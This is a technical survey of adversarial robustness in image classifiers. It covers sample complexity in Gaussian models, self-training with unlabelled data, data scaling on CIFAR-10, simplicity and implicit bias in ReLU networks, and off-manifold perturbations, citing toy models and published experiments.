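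A thresholding step removes the need for extra training examples. Before classifying an input, the learner replaces every non-negative coordinate with +1 and every negative one with −1. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate of ±1, so this restores the original input exactly. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, training on one example gives an error of about 0.002%, and thresholding keeps it there for every perturbation budget below 1. Without thresholding, even a linear classifier that uses the true θ fails on nearly every input at a budget of 0.25, because the average signal per coordinate is only 0.2 and the attack more than cancels it.

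MNIST digits are a natural test of thresholding because many of their pixels are almost fully black or white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with fixed thresholding filters, and the network then needed far fewer training digits to become robust. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, it came close to the best results of the time. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are not binary.

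### Sample size without a fixed distribution

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (September 2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors. This general theorem seems to contradict the Gaussian result. It belongs to the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, which fixes a family of classifiers and concerns how many examples are enough for every possible distribution. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) had described the known bounds as exponential in the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is.

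The two results are compatible because the ordinary sample requirement in this framework is set by the worst distribution. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, that requirement is already of order d examples. The Gaussian model is much easier, with ordinary learning needing one example and robust learning about ε²√d. Both numbers are below the worst case, so a guarantee that covers every distribution cannot show the gap between them.

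The number of examples needed also depends on how robustness is defined. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* reports that for some families of labelling rules, a robust learner needs a number of examples exponential in the input dimension. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) mentions a bound of this kind under the error-region definition. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers a weaker goal, which allows a classifier to fail on a small share of the perturbations around each input. It constructs a case in which this goal needs no more examples than ordinary learning, while full robustness needs more. But a classifier can meet the weaker goal and still have an error close to almost every point, as on the concentric spheres.

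### Unlabelled data

The extra examples in the Gaussian model do not need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) analyses self-training, in which the learner builds a classifier from the labelled examples, uses it to label the others, and averages again. In the worked example, a classifier trained on one labelled point labels three more points correctly almost every time. The average of all four then has a robust error of 0.03%, the same as with four true labels.

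Their theorem also holds when the first classifier is much weaker, with an error of up to about one third. Wrong labels weaken the signal in the second average, but at least a sixth of the signal remains, and the noise averages out. When a constant number of labels is enough for ordinary accuracy, the total number of inputs needed is still of order ε²√d. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reached similar conclusions in Gaussian models at about the same time.

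Irrelevant data make self-training less efficient. If only half of the unlabelled points contain any signal, the learner needs twice as many relevant points, and so four times as many unlabelled points in total.

Carmon and colleagues then tried the method on photographs. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled training images of CIFAR-10 and trained with TRADES. Compared with the earlier TRADES network, accuracy under their strongest attack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. AutoAttack later reduced the new network's accuracy under attack to 59.5%. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one. More data evidently improve robustness only if the training method is designed for it, which fits the earlier result that a million face images did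 not make an ordinarily trained network noticeably more robust.

Their experiment on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cut from street photographs, measured how much labels improve robustness. SVHN has 531,000 extra labelled training images. Adding these images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and including the labels added at most one more point.

### When more data widens a gap

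Chen and colleagues object that extra data can widen the gap in test loss on unperturbed inputs between a robust and a standard model trained on the same n examples. Their loss is −y·wᵀx, with a cap on the size of each weight. Their data are again two Gaussians, with a mean of μ or −μ in each coordinate.

Under this loss, the standard learner gives every coordinate the largest allowed weight, with the sign of its observed average. The robust learner does the same if the average is larger than ε and otherwise ignores the coordinate. When ε is greater than μ, every coordinate is a non-robust feature, so more data make the robust learner more likely to ignore each one, and the gap between the two models grows with every additional example. When ε is less than μ, the gap first grows and then shrinks to zero.

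The worked example belongs to the second case, with μ = 1, and the theorem guarantees that the gap in loss keeps growing up to at least 37 examples. Yet the averaging classifier had almost no errors, with or without an attack, after four examples. The two results concern different learners, and one measures loss while the other measures errors. The linear loss keeps falling as the score rises, even when the answer is already right, so a wider gap in loss need not mean more mistakes. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) continues this line of work and finds that more data can steadily help a robust model, steadily hurt it, or do first one and then the other.

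### More data on images

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues showed that a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 was vulnerable mainly on new images. Under attack, it classified almost all the training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90%, and the difference between training and test images was small. They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and on all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more examples than reaching it without one.

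Later gains relied heavily on synthetic images. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the best results before theirs were 70.69% and then 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own network reached 73.71% in 2024 after training on 500 million samples. Another of their networks trained only on synthetic images and still reached 71.7%. The networks also became larger over these years, so the gains did not come from data alone.

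To separate the two effects, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss with the formula

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computing power was to increase N and D at about the same rate. With poor ones, extra images were worth less. The fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy even with unlimited perfect data, and the researchers attribute this limit to attacked images that no longer match their labels. They estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, so more data alone is not a practical route.

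The Gaussian model does not explain why synthetic images help. A generator fitted to n examples in that model would produce points centred on their average, w, so averaging those points would only recover w. If an image generator has learned from the same photographs as the classifier, its benefit must come from something else, such as assumptions about images built into its design.

No clearly better result on this benchmark has appeared since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard. But the leaderboard may be out of date, because *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, lists 98 RobustBench models in this category, all dated between 2018 and 2024. Synthetic images also help with certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no attack within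 the budget can succeed. In *LipNeXt* (2026), certified accuracy fell as the networks grew, and adding generated images to the training set solved the problem.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on much larger datasets, of between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It tested a different kind of robustness, using attacks that covered images with geometric patterns, corrupted them or changed their style, with no limit on the size of the change. Each tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' success rate. On the fitted line, the rate fell from about 36% to 23% over the whole range of dataset sizes. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and some trained on small, carefully selected datasets were more robust than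 others trained on far more images.

### The square-root law remains untested on images

None of these experiments tests whether the number of examples needed for robustness grows like √d. A test would have to fix a target robust accuracy, vary the dimension d, and count the training examples needed at each value. Schmidt and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues varied the number of examples but kept each dataset's resolution fixed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the resolution instead, training 16 models at each one and measuring how large a perturbation the attacks needed.

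Even a direct test would be hard to interpret. Enlarging a photograph adds pixels that closely resemble their neighbours, while the theorem assumes independent noise in every coordinate. It also assumes that the noise grows with the dimension, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in real images may be much smaller than their model requires. They add that the bound might not apply to a learner with suitable prior knowledge, because it concerns learners that must work for most possible values of θ. Convolutional networks have some of this knowledge built in.

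## How training picks a fragile boundary when a robust one exists

A robust boundary exists for Richardson and Weiss's symmetric face images, but ordinary training did not find it, no matter how many examples it had. This failure must come partly from which boundary training selects.

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. The implicit bias of a training method is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Simplicity bias is the narrower claim that training reaches solutions that are simple in some stated sense. Researchers have mostly studied both to explain why networks do well on new data, but both can also reduce robustness. In this section, the margin is the distance from one class to the boundary, or half the full gap between the classes.

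### One easy coordinate among many hard ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, designed toy distributions in which every coordinate determines the label on its own, but some need a more complicated boundary than others. They use two main kinds of coordinate:

- A linear coordinate lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other. A single cut at zero separates the classes.
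- A k-slab coordinate lies in one of k separate intervals between −1 and 1, and the labels of the intervals alternate. Separating the classes takes k − 1 cuts. With five slabs, each interval is 0.24 wide and the gaps between them are 0.2 wide.

The simplest coordinate is the one that needs the fewest cuts. The main dataset has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, which a random rotation mixes so that the label cannot be determined from any single input number.

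Each coordinate has the same margin of 0.1, but a classifier can get a wider margin by combining them. Two points from different classes differ by at least 0.2 in all 50 coordinates, so they are at least 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.41 apart. The best classifier therefore withstands every l2 perturbation shorter than 0.71, while a classifier that uses only the linear coordinate is guaranteed to withstand only those shorter than 0.1. These worst-case figures somewhat overstate the best classifier's advantage, because an average point is 0.55 from the linear boundary. But the advantage grows with the dimension. With 250 coordinates, the best classifier withstands perturbations up to a length of 1.58, while a length just over 1 is always enough to defeat the linear classifier.

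Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network uses by replacing some of them with values from other randomly chosen points. The new values look typical but carry no information about the label. They then measured the network's AUC, a score that is 1 when the network ranks the classes perfectly and about 0.5 when it guesses. The ranges below cover several network designs.

| Dataset | Simple part | Complex part | AUC with simple part randomised | AUC with complex part randomised |
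|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and five-slab | 1 linear coordinate | 49 five-slab coordinates | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab and seven-slab | 1 five-slab coordinate | 49 seven-slab coordinates | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Joined images | MNIST digit | CIFAR-10 photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks used only the simplest part. Randomising the complex coordinates did not even noticeably change the networks' raw scores. The second row shows that the effect does not require a linear coordinate, since the networks used a five-slab coordinate when the alternatives had seven slabs. The networks could also learn the slabs, reaching 100% accuracy on them when trained without the simple coordinate. Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the scale of the random starting weights made no difference. Starting from a network that already relied on slabs helped to some extent, but training still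 moved it towards the linear coordinate.

The bias can reduce ordinary accuracy too. In another dataset, 10% of the points have an uninformative value in the linear coordinate, which limits any rule that uses only that coordinate to 95% accuracy. The seven-slab coordinates still allow 100% accuracy. After a search over 180 combinations of training settings, the best networks reached about 95% on test data and still relied only on the linear coordinate.

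### How the easy coordinate wins

A theorem by Shah and colleagues explains the effect in a smaller example. The first coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a three-slab coordinate, which is 0 for class −1 and +1 or −1 with equal probability for class +1. The others are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with fixed output weights, and gradient descent adjusts the hidden weights.

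Each training step changes a hidden weight in proportion to the average of label times input over the examples that activate the unit. For the first coordinate this product is always +1, so every example pushes the weight the same way. For the second coordinate it is 0 for one class and +1 or −1 equally often for the other, so the pushes nearly cancel unless the unit already responds more strongly to one sign than the other. Meanwhile the first coordinate raises the correct score of every example towards 1, where the loss used in the theorem is zero and learning stops. The theorem shows that in d dimensions the weights on the first coordinate end up at least order √d times larger than those on the second.

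The theorem proves that the network neglects a useful coordinate, but in the distribution it covers, this reduces robustness only slightly. If we ignore the noise coordinates, points from opposite classes are √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 apart, so a classifier that used both coordinates would have a margin of 1.12, compared with 1 for the linear coordinate alone. Shah and colleagues state that the result also holds when the linear coordinate has a much smaller margin than the slab, which is the case that matters for adversarial examples.

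### Digits joined to photographs

The joined images repeat the test on pictures. Each image in one class combines a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and each image in the other combines a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Four standard convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy at telling the cars from the trucks without the digits. The results were the same for two other pairings of digits and photographs.

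A single perturbation designed to fool one of these networks on many images at once used 99.3% of its l2 budget on the digit half. On the slab data, networks of different designs learned nearly the same fragile rule, so one perturbation worked against all of them. This is another possible explanation for why attacks transfer between networks.

Adversarial training improved robustness without changing which part of the image the networks used. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.3, robust accuracy rose from almost zero to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs, although a column heading in their table implies the opposite and is probably a labelling error. Relying on the digits, the simplest feature, therefore cannot by itself explain why the networks are fragile without adversarial training, because the digits support a robust rule as well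 as a fragile one.

Another dataset tests adversarial training when the complex coordinates individually have wider margins. It has ten five-slab coordinates, each with a margin of 0.05, and ten seven-slab coordinates, each with a margin of 0.15. The researchers estimate the margin of the whole dataset at about 0.62, compared with 0.30 for the five-slab coordinates alone. Adversarially trained networks withstood l2 perturbations of up to 0.25 by combining several five-slab coordinates. At budgets of 0.30 and above, where they would have needed the seven-slab coordinates, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

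Photographs do not come with their simple and complex parts labelled, so *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) defines simplicity bias as dependence on only a few directions in the input space. It reports this bias in models trained on two photograph datasets, Imagenette and Waterbirds. Combining these models with others trained on the features they ignored improved robustness to Gaussian noise, though this is weaker evidence than robustness to adversarial attacks would be.

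### Clusters at right angles

A network trained on the slab data doesn't use some coordinates that would help. But a network can be fragile even when it uses every informative direction, as happens on a toy distribution made of clusters.

Suppose the data has k centres μ₁, …, μₖ, which are orthogonal unit vectors. Half are labelled +1 and half −1. Each data point is a randomly chosen centre plus a small amount of noise. Any two centres are √2 apart, so a rule that gives each point the label of its nearest centre has its boundary about √2/2 ≈ 0.71 from every data point, whatever the value of k.

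Now suppose that a network has only two effective hidden units, one for each class, and that each points in the average direction of its class. Up to scale, its output is

f(x) = max(0, Σ₊ μᵢᵀx) − max(0, Σ₋ μᵢᵀx),

where Σ₊ adds over the positive centres and Σ₋ over the negative ones. At a positive centre the first sum is 1 and the second is 0, so f = 1 and the answer is correct.

An attacker subtracts a small amount t along each positive centre and adds t along each negative centre. This lowers the first sum by kt/2 and raises the second by kt/2, so f = 1 − kt, which reaches zero at t = 1/k. The perturbation then moves the input by 1/k in each of k perpendicular directions, so its length is √k × 1/k = 1/√k.

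For k = 100, a total perturbation of just over 0.10 is enough to fool the network, compared with 0.71 for the nearest-centre rule. The perturbation moves the point only 0.01 along each centre. The attacked point is still by far closest to its original centre, so its true label has not changed, and the three definitions of an adversarial example agree. Reversing the sign of the perturbation fools the network on the negative clusters, so a single direction works for the whole dataset.

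A linear classifier that gives every centre a correct score of at least 1 needs a weight vector of length at least √k, so no flat boundary can have a margin larger than 1/√k. A robust boundary has to bend around the centres. The cluster example resembles the slab data in that the simplest boundary separating the classes is fragile.

### What gradient flow reaches in the limit

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem about whether training leads to a fragile boundary in two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights, which does not move the boundary. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their relative sizes converge.

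Earlier work had shown where they settle. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

minimise the sum of the squared weights, subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training point.

These conditions favour networks that fit the data with small weights. For a linear classifier, small weights mean a wide margin in the input space, so training converges to a classifier that is as robust as a linear one can be. But small weights can conflict with wide margins in a ReLU network.

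In the cluster example with k = 100, a fragile network with one unit per class can give every centre a correct score of 1 with a sum of squared weights of about 28. A robust network can use one unit per centre, each with a threshold so that it responds only near that centre. With thresholds at one half, its sum of squared weights, including the thresholds, is about 447. The fragile network's sum is far smaller, but this does not prove that training finds that network, because a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions need not have the smallest sum.

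Frei and colleagues prove fragility without assuming that each class merges into one direction. They show that every solution satisfying the conditions is sensitive to movement along all k centres at once. If c is the smaller class's share of the clusters, a perturbation of order 1/(c√k) changes the network's answer on nearly every point. (Their centres have length √d, so their distances are √d times those used here.) Its direction depends only on the cluster centres, so the same perturbation works against every network that training might reach. They also prove that these networks classify new points accurately, and that a robust network exists with as few as k hidden units.

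### Which premises the fragility depends on

The theorem holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights from which training fits the data, so a wider network does not help. The learning rule does matter, since Frei and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on tight clusters is both accurate and robust.

The centres must be nearly at right angles, and k must be small compared with the dimension d. For 100 exactly orthogonal clusters, the exact condition requires about 44,000 input dimensions when there is very little noise, and more than eight billion when the clusters are as wide as the theorem allows. The condition also makes the data linearly separable. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to many more clusters, where no flat boundary would separate the classes. With only a few clusters, the effect is mild. For k = 4, the merged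 network withstands perturbations of up to 0.50, which is not far below 0.71.

Each class must also contain a sizable fraction of the clusters. If only one cluster in 100 is positive, then c√k = 0.1 and the bound on the perturbation is too large to be informative.

### A different activation function

Changing the network can reverse the outcome on the same data. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the ReLU with a "polynomial ReLU". A unit with weights w and output weight v contributes

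v · max(0, wᵀx)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU unit. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ordinary response by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1, so the response is much weaker when x and w point in different directions. With 50 centres in a class, each centre has a cosine of 1/√50, or about 0.14, with the average direction. Setting p = 3 therefore reduces the response of the merged unit, which points in that direction, to 2% of its ordinary value. A unit that points directly at one centre keeps its full response to that centre.

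Comparing squared weights again shows how this changes which network has the smaller total. The figures are for k = 100 and a correct score of 1 at every centre, without thresholds.

| Power p | One unit per class | One unit per centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ReLU) | 28 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,414 | 200 |

The order reverses after p = 2. This fits a conjecture by Min and Vidal that gradient flow from small random starting weights learns the average directions when p = 1 and the individual centres when p is at least 3. If p is too large, the units respond to almost nothing and training stalls.

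Separate units alone are not enough. With ordinary ReLUs and no thresholds, an attacker can change the answer with a perturbation of length 1/√51, or 0.14, by slightly activating all 50 units of the other class. Raising the responses to a power p ≥ 2 makes many small activations count for little. Min and Vidal prove that, with this change, the network with one unit per centre withstands nearly all perturbations shorter than 0.71, the same as the nearest-centre rule, provided that the noise is small enough. They also prove that the merged ReLU network fails at a perturbation length just over 1/√k.

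These proofs concern networks that the researchers constructed by hand. The claim that training finds them is a conjecture in the 2024 paper, supported by a partial analysis and experiments. However, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, credit Min and Vidal with a proof that gradient flow reaches robust solutions with polynomial ReLUs. Min and Vidal also report that these activations made shallow networks much more robust on real datasets, where the clusters are not known to be orthogonal.

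### Training that stops before the limit

Theorems about the limit of training may not describe a network after a realistic number of steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues measure how long training takes to approach that limit in about the smallest possible case. The input is a single number, the training set has one point at −1 and one at +1, and the network has two ReLU units. The most robust boundary is at zero, and both gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent eventually reach it.

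After each unit has specialised in one of the two points, the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the units' weights and b₁ and b₂ are their thresholds. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, because the loss shrinks as the weights grow and each step becomes smaller. The distance from the best boundary therefore falls like 1/ln(t) after t steps, except for starting weights that happen to make the constant zero.

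If the numerator settles at 1 and the step size is 1, the boundary is about 0.14 from zero after a thousand steps and 0.07 after a million. Halving that again takes about a trillion steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow, and argue that larger networks are unlikely to do better. But slow progress towards the optimum leaves a network fragile only if its boundary starts far from the optimum, and in this example the boundary is already 0.86 from the nearer training point after a thousand steps, when the best possible distance is 1.

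Slow convergence is also a reason for caution about the cluster theorem, which describes a fragile solution that training approaches in the limit but does not bound how many steps a network needs to come near it. Faster versions of gradient descent exist for linear models, but they may lead a ReLU network to a different solution.

### Untrained networks as a control

Networks can be fragile before any training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that for a fixed input in d dimensions, a convolutional network with random weights almost always has a perturbation of about 1/√d of the input's norm that changes the sign of its output. Earlier researchers had proved similar results for fully connected networks and shown that a single gradient step can find such a perturbation.

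The proof relies on the first layer's weights being equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating the input has the same effect as drawing a new network. If the activation function is odd, meaning that negating its input negates its output, then a network gives a positive output on half of all rotated versions of the input and a negative output on the other half. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign. A separate theorem covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers.

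The theorem's constants make its guarantee weak at realistic sizes. For a fully connected network with odd activations and 3,072 inputs (the size of a CIFAR-10 image), it guarantees only that a perturbation of about 23% of the input's length will work with 99% probability. For a convolutional network, d is the number of values at each position in the image. A colour photograph has three, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a convolutional network that takes ordinary pixels as input.

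This kind of fragility does not depend on a data distribution, because the theorem uses the prediction-change definition, fixes the input and draws only the weights at random. A small input change that alters a network's prediction is therefore not enough to show that the network has learned a fragile pattern from its data. But a random network is useless as a classifier, so the theorem cannot explain why networks remain fragile after they become accurate.

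The orthogonal clusters suggest how training data affect robustness. With 100 clusters in 44,000 dimensions, the random-network scale of 1/√d is about 0.005, while the merged network fails at a perturbation of size 0.10 and the nearest-centre rule at 0.71. If we ignore the unknown constants, training makes the network about twenty times as robust as a random one, but only about a seventh as robust as it could be. After training, the number of clusters determines the size of the smallest successful perturbation. This holds only where training has reshaped the weights, and ordinary gradient descent leaves the random starting weights unchanged in directions where the training data never vary.

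## Data on a thin surface: perturbations that leave it

When data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input, there are many directions in which the training data never vary. An on-manifold perturbation moves a data point to another point on the surface, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it off the surface. An attack can combine the two, so researchers split a small perturbation into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it.

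The codimension of a surface is the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the surface. It equals the number of independent directions perpendicular to the surface. A circle has codimension 1 in a plane and codimension 499 in a 500-dimensional input space. The spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have codimension 1, because a sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface.

### Weights that training never changes

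The output of a hidden unit with weights w depends on the product wᵀx. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on a training example x with respect to w is a multiple of x, so each gradient step changes w by a weighted sum of training inputs. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace through the origin, the total change in w lies in it too, and the part of w perpendicular to the subspace keeps its starting value. (A flat surface that misses the origin adds only one more trained direction.) The perpendicular part doesn't affect the unit's output on the data, because its product with every data point is zero, but it can change the output when an attacker adds a perpendicular perturbation.

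Suppose that inputs have 1,000 coordinates, but the data occur only at +1 and −1 on the first axis, with the sign as the label. A linear classifier has learned a weight of 5 on the first coordinate, and its other 999 weights still have their starting size of 0.5. At +1 its output is 5, and the distance to the boundary is the output divided by the length of the weight vector:

5 / √(5² + 999 × 0.5²) = 5/16.6 ≈ 0.30.

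The best boundary is at distance 1. The classifier makes no errors on the data, but an l2 perturbation of just over 0.30 changes its prediction, as does changing every coordinate by 0.01.

Training for longer barely helps. The boundary would be 0.95 away if the trained weight grew to 50, but that would take more than 10²¹ steps with the logistic loss and a step size of 1. Starting with weights a tenth as large gives the same distance immediately. A penalty on squared weights also increases the distance, because it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, while the loss increases only the trained weight. If that number is 0.999, the other weights shrink tenfold in about 2,300 steps.

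### The theorem for two-layer networks

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends this argument to networks with m hidden ReLU units. Only the first layer is trained, and its initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, where d is the input dimension. The output weights are fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. The data lie in a linear subspace with ℓ directions perpendicular to it, and can have any arrangement within the subspace and any labels.

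The first result is a lower bound on how steeply the network's output changes as an input moves off the subspace. At a data point where k hidden units are active, the part of the output's gradient perpendicular to the subspace almost always has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)). The bound is 0.49 if half of the units are active and the data occupy 28 of 784 dimensions.

A steep gradient at one point does not prove that the answer changes nearby, so Melamed and colleagues also construct a perturbation. They assume that ℓ is at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). With high probability, a perpendicular perturbation then reverses the network's answer at x, and its length is at most

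8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ).

Here N(x) is the network's output and k′ is the number of active units that push it towards the other class. The perturbation lies along the sum of the perpendicular weights of all units with negative output weights, minus the same sum for the positive units. In high dimensions these random weights are almost at right angles to each other, so moving in this direction activates the negative units more strongly and the positive units less. The same direction works for every input in one class, and its reverse works for every input in the other.

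The bound is useful in very high dimensions. Training nearly stops once the lowest correct score reaches about (log d)², while an input whose coordinates have a typical size of 1 has length √d, which grows much faster. The bound is weak at practical sizes. With 784 input coordinates and 28-dimensional data, the condition on ℓ allows at most three hidden units. If k′ is a quarter of m, the bound on length is about 46 times the output, but a typical input has length 28. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition on ℓ as a limitation of their proof.

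Their experiments support the mechanism beyond these limits. They trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. When the first layer's starting weights were smaller, unrestricted and perpendicular attacks both needed larger perturbations. Attacks confined to the data's subspace were almost unaffected, as the derivation predicts.

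### Circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, designed two toy distributions whose codimension they could raise without making the data sparser. They gave every point within the perturbation budget of a class's surface the label of that class, so perturbed points also have a known correct label.

- CIRCLES has two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3. Both lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, and all other coordinates are zero. The training set has 1,000 random points on each circle.
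- PLANES has two flat squares with sides of length 20, one where the last coordinate is 0 and one where it is 2. The training points form a grid, and the test points are at the centres of the grid's cells.

In both datasets, the best boundary is at distance 1 from each class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked ordinarily trained networks on CIRCLES with either a single gradient step or repeated gradient steps. Averaged over 20 trainings, the networks became steadily less robust as the codimension rose. The extra coordinates are zero in every training point, so the first-layer weights on them receive no gradient.

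A nearest-neighbour classifier was almost perfect on the same attacked points at every codimension. A perturbation perpendicular to the plane of the circles adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so the nearest training point stays the same. But these attacks targeted the networks rather than the nearest-neighbour classifier. On MNIST, an attack designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers fooled them, although an adversarially trained network resisted it.

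Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between each perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The last column below gives the calculated probability that a random direction would be as close to perpendicular.

| Codimension of the circles | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
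| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

The attacks clearly favour perpendicular directions at low codimension. But at codimension 500, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular, so the 93% is not evidence of a preference.

Adversarial training gives the untrained weights a gradient, because attacked inputs leave the surface. On PLANES, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks against PGD with a budget of 1 and still found errors at smaller budgets. These budgets shrank as the codimension rose. They attribute this to the training covering so little of the space around the surface. For 450 training points on PLANES, their bound implies that at most 3.5/d of the volume within distance 1 of the squares is also within distance 1 of a training point, where d is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions this is 0.7%.

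Volume is misleading here because nearly all of it is at the edge of the region. With 6,498 training points, the share of the volume in 500 dimensions is still at most about 10%, but every point on the squares is within 0.25 of a training point. By Pythagoras, every perturbation up to 0.97 then stays within 1 of a training point. A network that was correct throughout the region it trained on would therefore be robust up to 0.97. But the networks trained on 6,498 points were less robust than nearest neighbours with 450 training points, so adversarial training probably left errors inside the region it was supposed to cover.

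The comparison also favours nearest neighbours. If both squares use the same grid, the nearest-neighbour boundary is exactly halfway between them, whatever the spacing.

### Squiggles: images with a known surface

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built Squiggles, a dataset of images that look more like something a person would classify than circles and planes do. The task is to tell whether a curve crosses itself. Their main generator draws a curve by adding 300 sine waves with random amplitudes, frequencies and phases, then takes 100 points along it. A geometry program checks whether the line through these points crosses itself. The generator then makes a 60 by 60 greyscale image in which a pixel's brightness depends on its distance from the nearest of the 100 points.

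The generator has 1,200 random variables, but each image depends only on the two coordinates of 100 points. The images therefore lie on a surface of dimension at most 200 and codimension at least 3,400 in a 3,600-dimensional space.

Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer convolutional network, on 66 million images without repeating any, and it reached 98.75% test accuracy. They attacked it with PGD in two ways, changing either the pixels or the generator's variables. An attack on the generator's variables always produces another valid squiggle, and the program recomputes its label, so the network makes an error only if it misclassifies the new squiggle.

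| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | Generator's variables, strongest of nine sizes | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, l2 size 0.15 | 12.86% |
| With pixel noise | Pixels, l2 size 0.15 | 92.84% |

The sizes of the two attacks are not comparable, because one changes pixels and the other changes the generator's variables. But making the on-manifold attack larger did not make it stronger. Large changes often altered the true label and produced curves that were easier to classify.

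Of the images that the network misclassified without an attack, 53% were so close to the true boundary that a tiny change to the generator's variables would add or remove a crossing. Only 6% of all images were that close. On-manifold attacks also tended to succeed on difficult curves, while pixel attacks succeeded on both easy and difficult curves.

For the noise-trained network, the researchers added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.08 to every pixel. This noise has an average length of 4.8, so a perturbation of 0.15 stays well inside the region that the training covers. The linear example suggests why training on noise helps. Noise with standard deviation 0.3 in all 1,000 coordinates would make that classifier wrong on about 16% of noisy inputs, mostly because of the untrained weights, so training on noisy inputs would shrink those weights. Most attacks that still succeeded on the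 noise-trained squiggle network involved difficult curves.

Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that noise training worked much better on Squiggles than in earlier tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They expect noise training to need more data as the number of pixels grows.

### The dimpled-manifold account

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that the decision boundary of a trained network runs almost parallel to the data surface. They trained a network on two classes arranged like the squares of a chessboard on a horizontal sheet in three dimensions. A robust boundary would have vertical walls between the squares, but the network's boundary lay close to the whole sheet, passing just below one class and just above the other.

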